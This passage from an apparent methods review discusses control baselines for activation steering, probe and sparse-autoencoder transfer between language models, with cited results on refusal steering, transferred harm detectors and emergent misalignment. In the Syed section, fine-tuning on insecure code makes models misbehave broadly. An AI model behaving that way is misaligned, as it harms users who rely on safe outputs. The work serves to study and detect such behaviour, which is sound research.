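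Real differences are not identical, but they can share enough for this to matter. Luo and colleagues show that the typical cosine between a shuffled vector and the real one is roughly

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i^{\top} u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}}$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along the real direction. The number of pairs has dropped out, so more data doesn't fix the problem. In their main test $A$ was 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The real vector therefore failed this control partly because it was competing with near copies of itself. Researchers who use label shuffling should publish the cosines along with the result.

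When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 control directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector produced 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. A transferred vector with a low cosine with the native one might therefore steer nearly as well. They tested only one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The wrong-layer control needs a layer some distance away, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar vectors. The wrong source must be chosen just as carefully. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems in 12 languages with worked examples in English. They steered with the average difference between activations on parallel texts in English and the language of the problem. They also tried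 other languages' vectors and random ones, all scaled to the same length and tuned by the same search.

| Steering vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Random (three draws) | 62.4% |
| Most distant language | 62.1% |
| Nearest language | 63.6% |
| Own language | 65.9% |

Random vectors produced 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain, which could be chance with 84 questions per language. The nearest language's vector produced over half the gain, but Catalan and Galician are similar, so a Catalan vector that helps with Galician does little to show that the Galician vector is unspecific. The most distant language's vector is a better lower reference, and the nearest language's vector can be used to test how specific the effect is.

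### Matching by length and by side effect

A control vector has to disrupt the model as much as the real one does. Most studies match the two vectors' lengths, which is simple and needs no extra runs. But the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others, so two vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts.

In the Gemma pilot of Jung and colleagues, all 30 stories at the two highest strengths degenerated and contained no events, whether the researchers added the social direction or subtracted it. The share of social events fell by 24 to 26 points both ways. Random vectors of the same length produced no degenerate stories, so with only that control, the researchers would have mistaken the damage this direction did to the text for a specific suppression of social events. Reversing the vector exposed the problem, since adding a real social direction should raise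 the share.

The alternative is to match the *side effect*, which is how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Researchers usually measure it as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a vector $v$ with strength $c$, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

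where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. If $v^{\top} F v$ is nine times larger for the real vector than for a random one of the same length, the real vector has nine times the side effect, and the random one has to be three times as long to match it. The approximation holds only for small pushes, so in practice the researcher searches for the strength that gives the right KL. Luo and colleagues do this on neutral prompts, accept anything from 0.09 to 0.11, and never look at the behaviour scores while searching.

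Isotropic random directions, matched to the real vector on the side effect, still produced 26.5% of its effect on average. The real vector's effect was far larger and changed sign when the vector was reversed, so it was not just general disruption. But a comparison with no steering would have overstated the part of the effect specific to that vector by more than a third.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found much weaker effects from random directions. The study covers seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss on three capability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then fixed the setting and tested it on new data. This gave 109 different settings, each tested against 20 directions of each control type. The gain is the change in the probability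 of the intended answer. The last column combines the figures for the four models.

| Vector | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.124 | |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled, same length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same side effect | 0.003 | 84% |

The capability limits excluded the strongest pushes, which may explain part of the difference from Luo and colleagues. Averaging may explain another part, because some of the 109 settings aim to raise a behaviour and others to lower it, and any movement in the intended direction counts as a gain. If random pushes always made a model refuse less, they would count as a gain in settings that aim for less refusal and a loss in settings that aim for more, and the two would cancel. A study of suppression should therefore report the random effect for suppression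 alone.

The averages also hide a difference between the controls, which the last column shows. Individual shuffled vectors can have strong effects, but these average to nearly zero because the vectors point along the real one about as often as against it. In Llama 3.1, the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls at only 53% of settings, compared with 91% for random vectors of the same length.

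KL can also miss damage, because it covers only the texts the researcher measures it on. Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 10 points. Neither test was among the protected benchmarks. The texts used to measure KL should include ordinary prose and some text close to the intended use.

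Even a vector that beats all these controls may not be acting on the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed which letter stood for which answer. In one arrangement, even after they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors, the steering vectors pushed the model strongly towards the old letter (by 3.0 on a log-likelihood scale) and slightly away from the intended meaning (by 0.3). The random control showed that the direction had more effect than random ones, but couldn't show whether it was about social norms or the letter C.

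### How many random directions to draw

If the real vector were just another draw from the control family, it would be equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking of itself and its $B$ controls. The chance of finishing first would be $1/(B+1)$. When $b$ of the controls do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Some software leaves out the added ones and returns $b/B$, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this raises the rate of false positives. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula above is exact.

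Twenty draws are therefore just enough for one test at the 5% level, provided that no control matches the real vector, but too few for several tests. Luo and colleagues started with 100 draws from each of three control families and wanted significance at 1%. Their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so even the strongest vector could not score below 3/101, or 0.03. They moved to 320 draws, which lowered the minimum to 3/321, or 0.009. Raj treats the 20-draw percentiles as descriptive, which seems right. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values lies at or just below the largest of them, so a new random direction would exceed it with a probability of at least 1 in 21, about twice the expected 2.5%.

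Using few draws also makes it hard to estimate how common strong random directions are. If none of 20 random vectors matches the real vector, the true proportion that would match could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With none out of 320, that upper limit is below 1%. A single random vector, as in the experiment of Jung and colleagues, can show that random pushes can do harm, but not how much their effects vary. Reducing noise from the test prompts requires more prompts rather than more draws.

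### Ten directions in four model families

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared both native and transferred vectors with random controls. Syed trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can cause bad behaviour well outside coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed measured how many of 115 responses contained unwanted code. The count was 4 in every model before the training and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

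Each native vector is the mean activation of the retrained model minus that of the original, at the last layer and last prompt token. Syed subtracted it at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and kept the best result. Syed also used ridge regression to transfer the vectors between models. The transferred vectors had a substantial effect in six of the 12 ordered pairs of models and changed at most one response in the other six. Each control had the same length as the vector under test and passed if it achieved less than half the real vector's reduction.

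| Vector | Responses with code | Reduction | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Qwen | 70 → 32 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Native Llama | 83 → 32 | 51 | pass | pass | pass |
| Native Ministral | 55 → 17 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Native Gemma | 49 → 28 | 21 | fail | pass | pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | fail | fail | fail |
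| Gemma to Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | fail | fail | fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | fail | fail | pass |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | fail | fail | fail |

Every transferred vector failed the random control, even though transfer had large effects compared with no steering. Gemma's vector removed more code from Qwen's responses than Qwen's own vector did, and Qwen's vector produced 90% of the native effect in Llama. Syed concludes that transferred vectors disrupt the model generally, while native vectors have specific effects.

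The pass rule is too coarse to settle this. A random vector that removed code from 25 of Llama's responses would count as a pass against the native reduction of 51, even though about half the effect would then not be specific to the native vector. The Ministral vector removed code from only 13 of Llama's responses, so it would fail if a control reached 7. Llama's count differed by 11 between two runs with no steering (72 and 83), so such a failure could easily be noise.

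A failure also doesn't mean that the random vector did as well as the real one. In the transfer from Qwen to Llama, the random control removed code from at least 23 responses, so there may be up to 23 others where only the transferred direction removed it. Syed reports whether these controls passed or failed but not the counts, so the effect specific to the transferred direction could be anywhere from nothing to half the total.

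On native Gemma, the random control failed with the default seed and passed with three others, so the result can depend on a single draw. One of the four random directions removed code from at least 11 responses, but four draws are too few to say whether such directions are common or rare. The orthogonal control passed, although in these models it is practically another isotropic draw. In the transfer from Gemma to Qwen, the random control also failed and the orthogonal one passed. Syed reports extra seeds only for native Gemma, but should have used the same number of draws for every vector, at least 20, and published all the counts.

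### Were the transferred vectors simply longer?

In the native test on Llama, the random and orthogonal vectors changed at most 2 of 115 responses, but in the transfer from Qwen, the random vector changed at least 23. This is odd because both tests used random directions in the same model, at the same layer, on the same prompts. A random vector contains nothing from the source model and takes only its length from the vector under test.

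Syed suggests that the target model may be sensitive in a small subspace near the misalignment direction. Isotropic vectors are nearly orthogonal to any small subspace, so this would not explain why they became effective, whereas greater vector length easily would.

Syed reports no vector lengths, but the published effect sizes contain a clue. The value is 18.6 for the native Llama vector and 222.9 for the one from Gemma. Syed calls these Cohen's $d$, which is the same measure of separation as $d'$ and does not depend on the vector's length. But the Gemma vector classified only 87% of Llama's activations correctly, and for normally distributed scores that corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.3. The numbers look more like raw differences between the mean scores. Write $\delta$ for the native vector and $t$ for the transferred one. Since $\delta$ is itself the difference between the two mean activations,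 the raw differences would be

$$\delta^{\top}\delta = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 = 18.6, \qquad \delta^{\top} t = 222.9$$

The product $\delta^{\top} t$ cannot exceed $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert$, so

$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{222.9}{18.6} \approx 12$$

On this reading, the transferred vector was at least 12 times as long as the native one. Even at the lowest strength, it would have been three times as large as the native vector at full strength. For Ministral, the same calculation (24.0 native, 227.5 from Gemma) gives a ratio of at least 9. This reading rests on a guess about how Syed computed the effect sizes, but it fits how the random controls behaved.

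The vector's length may have mattered even more because the intervention changed the last layer's output at the end of the prompt. After that layer, the model only has to choose the next token, so the change directly affects only the first token of the response. A long enough vector in almost any direction will change that token, and a response that no longer opens with code may well continue in prose.

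If length is the cause, Syed's experiment shows that the transferred vectors were unspecific at the strengths used, but they might still be specific at lower ones. Syed recommends nonlinear maps or native probes instead of linear transfer. An easier first step would be to scale the transferred vector to the native vector's length and repeat the test, then repeat it with the side effects matched. Reporting each push as a fraction of the typical activation's length, as Raj does, would have revealed the problem immediately. Sending random source directions through the map would also help, because the map stretches them in the same way as the real vector.

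When the native and transferred vectors differ in length, each needs its own lower reference. Write $L_T$ for the effect of random vectors matched to the transferred vector and $L_N$ for the effect of those matched to the native one. The retained share becomes

$$\frac{T - L_T}{N - L_N}$$

For the transfer from Qwen to Llama, $L_T$ is at least 23 and $L_N$ is at most 2. The share is therefore at most $(46 - 23)/(51 - 2)$, or 47%, whereas the comparison with no steering gives 90%.

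## Random and mismatched maps as a lower reference

A transferred vector can beat every random direction in the target model even if the source tool contributed nothing. Comparing the vector with random directions tests whether its direction matters, but that direction may have come from the map. A flexible map fitted on texts about a concept can turn almost any source vector into the target model's own direction for that concept, which then works as well as a native tool. To test for this, a researcher has to change the map or what goes into it.

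### How a map can supply the concept

Suppose a researcher fits a map on harmful requests ($y = 1$) and an equal number of harmless ones ($y = -1$), and that the two models have nothing in common except that each represents this label:

$$h_A = y\,a + \varepsilon_A, \qquad h_B = y\,b + \varepsilon_B$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the models' own harm directions, and the rest of the source activation, $\varepsilon_A$, is unrelated to the rest of the target activation, $\varepsilon_B$. With plenty of texts, ridge regression gives

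$$M = b\,a^{\top}(a a^{\top} + S_A)^{-1}, \qquad M v = b \,\big[a^{\top}(a a^{\top} + S_A)^{-1} v\big]$$

where $S_A$ is the covariance of $\varepsilon_A$ with the ridge penalty added to its diagonal. The bracket is a single number, so every source vector $v$, whatever it meant in the source model, comes out pointing along $b$ or directly against it. A random $v$ usually comes out short, but rescaling it to a standard length, as many studies do, hides this.

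The same happens to probes. Under the probe rule, a source probe $w$ becomes

$$N^{\top} w = (b b^{\top} + S_B)^{-1} b \,\big[a^{\top} w\big]$$

Apart from the number in the bracket, this is what linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of building a probe, would give on the target model with the same penalty. If that native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a random source probe sent through the map will also have an AUROC of 0.97, or 0.03 if its sign is reversed.

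Real models share more than one label, so real maps are less extreme. But in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a clear leak in ridge maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. After mapping, random source directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, which is its mean activation on harmful prompts minus that on harmless ones. Most of their models have a width of 4,096, at which a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.016.

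Model stitching has the same weakness. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took an image network trained on handwritten digits and replaced the activations entering its later layers with noise. They drew ten random vectors, one for each digit, and made 6,000 noisy samples of each. After they trained a connecting layer, the digit network classified these samples at least as accurately as real digits, although only the class labels linked the noise to the digits. When they instead used activations from a network trained only on plain patches of colour, accuracy reached 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network alone on real digits.

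A map that only predicts activations can have this problem too. If the texts used to fit the map fall into two sharply different classes, the difference between them may be the largest pattern in both sets of activations, and the map will learn it even without labels.

### Controls for the map

The controls below run roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest.

| Control | What the researcher does | What success suggests |
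|---|---|---|
| Untrained map | Keeps the map's form but gives it random weights | Fitting the map mattered |
| Random rotation | Draws a rotation at random | Preserving lengths and angles is not enough |
| Mismatched-pair map | Shuffles which source activation goes with which target activation, then fits as usual | The pairing of texts mattered |
| Random source direction | Sends random vectors through the real map | The source tool mattered |
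| Neutral text | Fits the real map on texts not chosen for the concept | The fitting texts did not give away the concept |
| Rotation only | Allows the real map to rotate but not to stretch | The map did not squeeze many directions into one |

The neutral-text and rotation-only controls restrict the real map, and the transferred tool passes if it still works under those restrictions. Each of the other four controls gives a lower reference.

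An untrained map is most useful as a control when the trained map is nonlinear. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small neural network that converts one model's activation for a question into another model's. The test is whether the nearest of 20 target activations belongs to the same question, so chance is 5%. If guesses were independent, a map would need at least four right answers out of 20 before luck became an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would do that well only 1.6% of the time. The control is the same network with random weights, which checks whether the architecture produces matches by itself. For a linear map, this control adds little because a random matrix turns a steering vector into a random direction, and the researcher should already have tested random directions.

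A random rotation has the same limitation. It turns a single vector into a random vector of the same length, so it is more useful than drawing a random vector only when the researcher maps many directions at once and wants to keep the angles between them.

An untrained source network, like the one Bansal and colleagues used in stitching, is a harder test because the map can still learn. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using such a network to measure unwanted learning.

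A mismatched-pair map is fitted on the same two sets of activations, with the same sample size and penalty, but with the texts paired at random. As with random directions, the researcher needs many draws. But an ordinary shuffle also breaks the link between labels. In the example above, where the models share only the label, a map fitted on shuffled pairs would fail, while the correctly paired map would give a perfect copy of the native tool. The transferred tool would therefore pass the control even though the source tool had contributed only a sign.

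A better version shuffles texts only within the harmful and harmless groups. In the example, this leaves $b\,a^{\top}$ intact, so the mismatched map would do as well as the real one, which would expose the problem. If the real map does clearly better than the mismatched one, the two models must share something more specific than the label.

Random source directions test the leak directly. For probes, the researcher should again consider each direction both as drawn and reversed. This control is harder to beat than a map fitted on shuffled pairs. In Bosco and Srinivasan's ridge maps, the real source direction reached a cosine of 0.95 with the target's refusal direction. Random directions through the real map reached as much as 0.515, whereas a map fitted on shuffled pairs gave only 0.17.

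Bosco and Srinivasan respond to the leak by removing each mapped random direction's component along the target's refusal direction. The remaining vector is a fair test of whether any other direction would have the same effect, but it no longer tests whether the map supplied the refusal direction, because the removed component was the evidence for that. A study should report results for the random directions both before and after this step.

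Fitting on neutral text avoids much of the problem, but even a neutral source such as an encyclopaedia has articles on crime and poison. The researcher can run a native probe over the fitting texts to see how much the concept varies in them. Some variation is necessary, because if the concept hardly varies, the ridge penalty shrinks its direction towards zero, and the transfer may fail even between models that represent the concept in the same way.

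A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot send every source vector to $b$, and it maps a random direction to another random direction. However, a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free parameters, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix, and it can take any one direction to any other. In the example, the cross-covariance is $b\,a^{\top}$, and the Procrustes solution sends $a$ exactly onto the line of $b$. Labelled fitting texts can therefore align the two harm directions even under a rotation. The strongest design fits a rotation on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker did this for probes and got good results in most of their model pairs.

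### Carrying a harm detector to a state-space model

Bosco and Srinivasan transferred a probe for harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. State-space models carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens as transformers do. On Falcon-Mamba, the researchers read the output of a layer's main block before it joins the residual stream.

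The researchers used a rotation rather than a ridge map because a ridge map could have produced the target's own direction. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 1.00 both on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and on pairs of prompts with matched wording and structure, which a probe for surface features could barely tell apart (0.54). The native probe also scored 1.00. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33.

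The correct pairing clearly mattered, but the reason is uncertain if the shuffle ignored the harmful and harmless labels on the fitting prompts, as it probably did. The models may share a detailed representation of harm, or the correct pairs may simply have been enough to align the harmful side of one model with the harmful side of the other. Shuffling within each class would have distinguished these explanations.

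An AUROC of 0.33 is also an awkward lower reference, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.67. This mismatched rotation therefore still picked up some of the difference between the classes, with the wrong sign. In other tests, mismatched rotations scored 0.43 on the recurrent model RWKV-6, 0.52 on the hybrid Zamba2 and 0.51 on BeaverTails, a second set of harmful prompts. The average over many shuffles should be close to 0.5, so using one low score as $L$ would make the retained share look too high.

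"Rotation" needs a qualification too. The researchers first standardised the activations, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. Without this step, the transferred refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the native one from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral, because Procrustes mainly aligns the entries that vary most. With it, the cosine was 0.998 in both cases. Write $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the diagonal matrices of standard deviations and $R$ for the rotation. In the original units, the map and its reverse are then

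$$M = D_B R D_A^{-1}, \qquad N = D_A R^{\top} D_B^{-1}$$

so the map does stretch the space, though only along the individual entries. The steering rule gives $D_B R D_A^{-1} v$ and the probe rule gives $D_B^{-1} R D_A w$. These are no longer the same, and anyone who standardises before a Procrustes fit has to choose the right one.

### Holding out a whole category

Scores of 1.00 cannot show where a transferred probe is weaker than a native one. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore turned to XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in eight categories, such as privacy and figurative language. They left out one category at a time, fitted the rotation and both probes on the other seven, and tested on the missing one. On average, both the native and the transferred probe scored 0.95. On the hardest category, discrimination, the native probe scored 0.78 and the transferred one 0.75. With chance as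 the lower reference, the retained share there is

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 89\%$$

Putting in 0.33 for chance would raise it to 93%.

The transferred probe beat a mismatched rotation in all 16 tests, eight from Llama and eight from Mistral. The 16 results are not independent because any two tests from the same source model share six of their seven fitting categories. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe won in all 14 categories, with an AUROC of 1.00.

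Across the XSTest categories, the native and transferred scores had a correlation of 0.99. This close match is good news for anyone who wants to use the probe, but it cannot show that the source model contributed anything. A map that merely reproduced the target's own harm direction would give a probe that failed on exactly the same prompts as the native one, and the correlation would be perfect. Bosco and Srinivasan's argument that such a map could not capture which categories were hard for the target therefore seems wrong. A better test would check whether the transferred probe also makes mistakes that the source probe makes and the native one doesn't.

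In a separate behavioural test, Bosco and Srinivasan found that the transferred direction generally affected refusals more than random controls did, though the difference was small at one site.

### The gain over a few labels

Their most practical result compares the transferred detector with a native one trained on few labels. Both used the same $k$ labelled prompts. The native detector was a difference of means. For the transferred detector, the researchers fitted a ridge map on the $k$ pairs of activations and used it to carry over a direction they had estimated from many labels on Llama. They tested both detectors on a category missing from the $k$ prompts, with 15 random draws for each of the eight categories.

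| Labelled prompts | Transferred AUROC | Native AUROC | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.032 (0.008 to 0.057) |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.042 (0.011 to 0.073) |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.038 (0.019 to 0.058) |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.040 (0.006 to 0.073) |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.046 (0.013 to 0.080) |

The intervals correctly treat the eight categories as the independent units, because the 15 draws for a category all share one test set. With 64 labels and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the native one caught 62.8%. The transferred detector had no advantage on categories that the labels did cover, where both detectors reached 1.00 with only four labels.

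What the source model contributes here is easier to see after rewriting the ridge formula. Let the columns of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the $k$ source and target activations. Then

$$M v = X_B\,(X_A^{\top} X_A + \lambda I)^{-1} X_A^{\top} v$$

The transferred direction is a weighted sum of the $k$ target activations. The weights are the prompts' scores on the source direction, corrected for similarity between prompts. The native difference of means is also a weighted sum of these activations, but it gives every harmful prompt the same positive weight and every harmless prompt the same negative weight. The transfer therefore replaces yes-or-no labels with the source model's graded scores.

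Sending a random source direction through the same $k$-pair map would give a lower reference for those scores, but Bosco and Srinivasan do not report this control. A rival method needs no map. The user labels as many new prompts as they like with the source detector, then trains a native detector on those labels. However, the fixed budget limits the transferred detector, since a user could fit the map on thousands of unlabelled prompts instead of 64.

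### Similarity scores that do not fall to zero

Researchers often support a transfer with a score for how similar the two models' activations are, or use such scores to choose layers. Many of these scores are well above zero for unrelated activations. A common one is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). With one row per text and every column centred, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

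For two independent sets of random activations with $n$ texts and width $d$, equally spread in all directions, the numerator averages about $n d^2$ and the denominator about $n d\,(n + d)$, so the score is about $d/(n+d)$. With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 texts, unrelated activations score about 0.80. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with $d/n$ and that Procrustes scores have the same problem. For the average overlap between two models' lists of $k$ nearest neighbours, the baseline is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts.

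Some versions of CKA correct for this bias. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, used one of these alongside other measures on three image networks with 2,048 images. The two controls were shuffling the images and comparing each trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture.

| Measure | Mismatched pairs | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, corrected | below 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
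| RSA (rank correlation of pairwise distances) | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Distance correlation | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Bures similarity | 0.26 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.38 |

RSA and distance correlation fall to about zero on mismatched pairs. They don't on untrained networks, because those networks still receive the same images. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) points out that random networks roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, and that images of the same kind often have similar pixels, as with the green landscapes behind animals. Mismatched pairs therefore give the score to expect when models process unrelated inputs, and the score for untrained networks also includes the similarity that comes from shared inputs without any learning.

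Bures similarity does not fall to zero in either case. It measures how well two sets of activations line up under the best possible rotation:

$$\frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_*}{\lVert X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Even between unrelated activations, some rotation fits the noise a little, and the many small singular values add up. CKA squares them first, which makes the small ones negligible. A researcher who reports how well a rotation-only map fits is reporting much the same quantity, and should report the fit on mismatched pairs next to it. Between different trained architectures, Armenta measured Bures similarities of 0.48 to 0.60, not far above the 0.38 for an untrained network, and declined to treat them as evidence of shared structure. The corrected CKA was 0.36 to 0.54 for the same comparisons, far above its controls.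 Procrustes distances have no natural zero, because they depend on the size of the activations and the number of inputs.

Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any measure with a maximum of 1. They shuffle the pairs 200 times, take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$, and report

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if the score $s$ is below $\tau$. It has the form of a retained share in which the native score is 1. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, which earlier work had reported to grow more alike as the models improved. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85.

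If a study reports the best of many layer pairs, it has to repeat the same search for each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers, then take the maximum again. Likewise, when a tool is transferred, each mismatched-pair map should get the same tuning budget as the real map. Related texts, such as a sentence and its first half, have to stay together in the shuffle if each supplies a pair.

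Random shuffling is a weak control for claims about fine detail. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, replaced every image's caption with that of a similar image. CKA between the image and text models was 0.66, compared with only 0.46 when they shuffled captions at random but left 80% of them in place. Yet two annotators agreed that about 61% of the substituted captions were wrong, and the rate at which models ranked an image's assigned caption first fell to about a tenth of its original value. CKA mostly reflects broad agreement about what kind of scene an image shows. For a map between language models, the equivalent control pairs each text with a different text that has the same subject and label.

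## Comparisons for a transferred sparse autoencoder

Researchers can judge a transferred sparse autoencoder by its reconstructions and by its individual features. For each kind of score, they need to compare it with both an autoencoder trained on the new model and one with random parts, because autoencoders with random parts score nearly as high as fully trained ones on several popular measures.

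### The transfer formula

Chen and colleagues transfer an autoencoder by placing it between two maps. The target-to-source map converts a target activation, the source autoencoder rewrites the result, and the source-to-target map brings it back. With $h_B \approx M h_A + b$ and $h_A \approx N h_B + c$ as before, this gives

$$f'(h_B) = \sigma\big(W_e (N h_B + c) + b_e\big) = \sigma\big((W_e N)\,h_B + (W_e c + b_e)\big)$$

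$$\hat{h}_B = M\Big(b_d + \sum_i f'_i\, d_i\Big) + b = (M b_d + b) + \sum_i f'_i\,(M d_i)$$

The result is an ordinary autoencoder on the target model that needs no further training. Its detecting weights are $W_e N$ and its directions are $M d_i$, since each row of $W_e$ follows the probe rule and each $d_i$ follows the steering rule. The formula includes the offset $b$ because the output is an activation rather than a displacement.

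The two maps merge into the weights only if every step outside $\sigma$ is affine. The public autoencoders for GPT-2 first normalise each activation, which isn't an affine step, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

### The rank limit

Every transferred direction $M d_i$ is a linear combination of the columns of $M$, which has one column for each of the source model's $d_A$ dimensions. The reconstructions therefore vary along at most $d_A$ dimensions, however many features there are. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so an autoencoder transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model misses at least 1,280 dimensions. Its detecting weights $W_e N$ are also limited to at most $d_A$ dimensions.

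The cost depends on how much the activations vary along the missing dimensions. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the target's principal components, then

$$\text{unexplained variance} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i > d_A} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The variance lost by mapping activations into a narrower space can be close to zero when a few components dominate, but it is large when all directions count equally. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects several models to one shared space of 3,072 dimensions, after rescaling each model's activations so that all directions have roughly equal variance. OLMo 2 7B has a width of 4,096, so at most about 75% (3,072/4,096) of its variance should remain after mapping into the space and back. This limit is approximate because the rescaling is approximate. OLMo kept 77% when it was trained together with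 the other models and 73% when it joined later. The other four models kept 97% to 99%.

### From Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B

Chen and colleagues measured each autoencoder on its own model and again after transfer to a larger model. Unexplained variance is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. Added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The last column is calculated from their separate test of the maps without an autoencoder.

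| Source → target | Unexplained variance | Added loss | Added loss from the maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.30 |

The 0.21 is the source autoencoder's score on the source model, so the rise from 0.21 to 0.42 does not measure the gap between a native and a transferred autoencoder. Chen and colleagues write that the transferred autoencoders are certainly worse than fully trained ones on the larger model, but they give no native scores for comparison. Native autoencoders were already available for Gemma, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had released them for every layer of both models in *Gemma Scope*.

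Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains the poor scores. But the maps alone have the same limit and add only 0.04 to the loss in the GPT-2 pair, so the limit can explain very little of the 0.96. For Gemma, the loss from the maps (0.30) and the source autoencoder's own loss (0.50) add up to nearly all of the 0.85, whereas for GPT-2 they add up to only 0.12. One possible reason is that the researchers trained each pair of maps to undo each other. The maps may then store information about the larger model in small variations of the smaller model's activations, which an autoencoder with 32 active features discards.

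### A native autoencoder of the same size and sparsity

The native autoencoder should have the same number of features as the transferred one, the same architecture and the same average number of active features per token. All of these matter. For example, Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features reconstruct better at a given sparsity. Transfer can also change the sparsity. Some autoencoders always keep a fixed number of features, but Gemma Scope's keep every feature above a threshold. Their average number of active features fell from 77 to 75 in the transfer to Gemma 9B. A map that mis-scaled the activations could change this average much more.

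Papers also define unexplained variance differently. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by the mean squared length of the activations instead of their variance. If the squared length of the mean activation is three times the variance, an autoencoder that always returns the mean explains 75% by this definition and 0% by the usual one.

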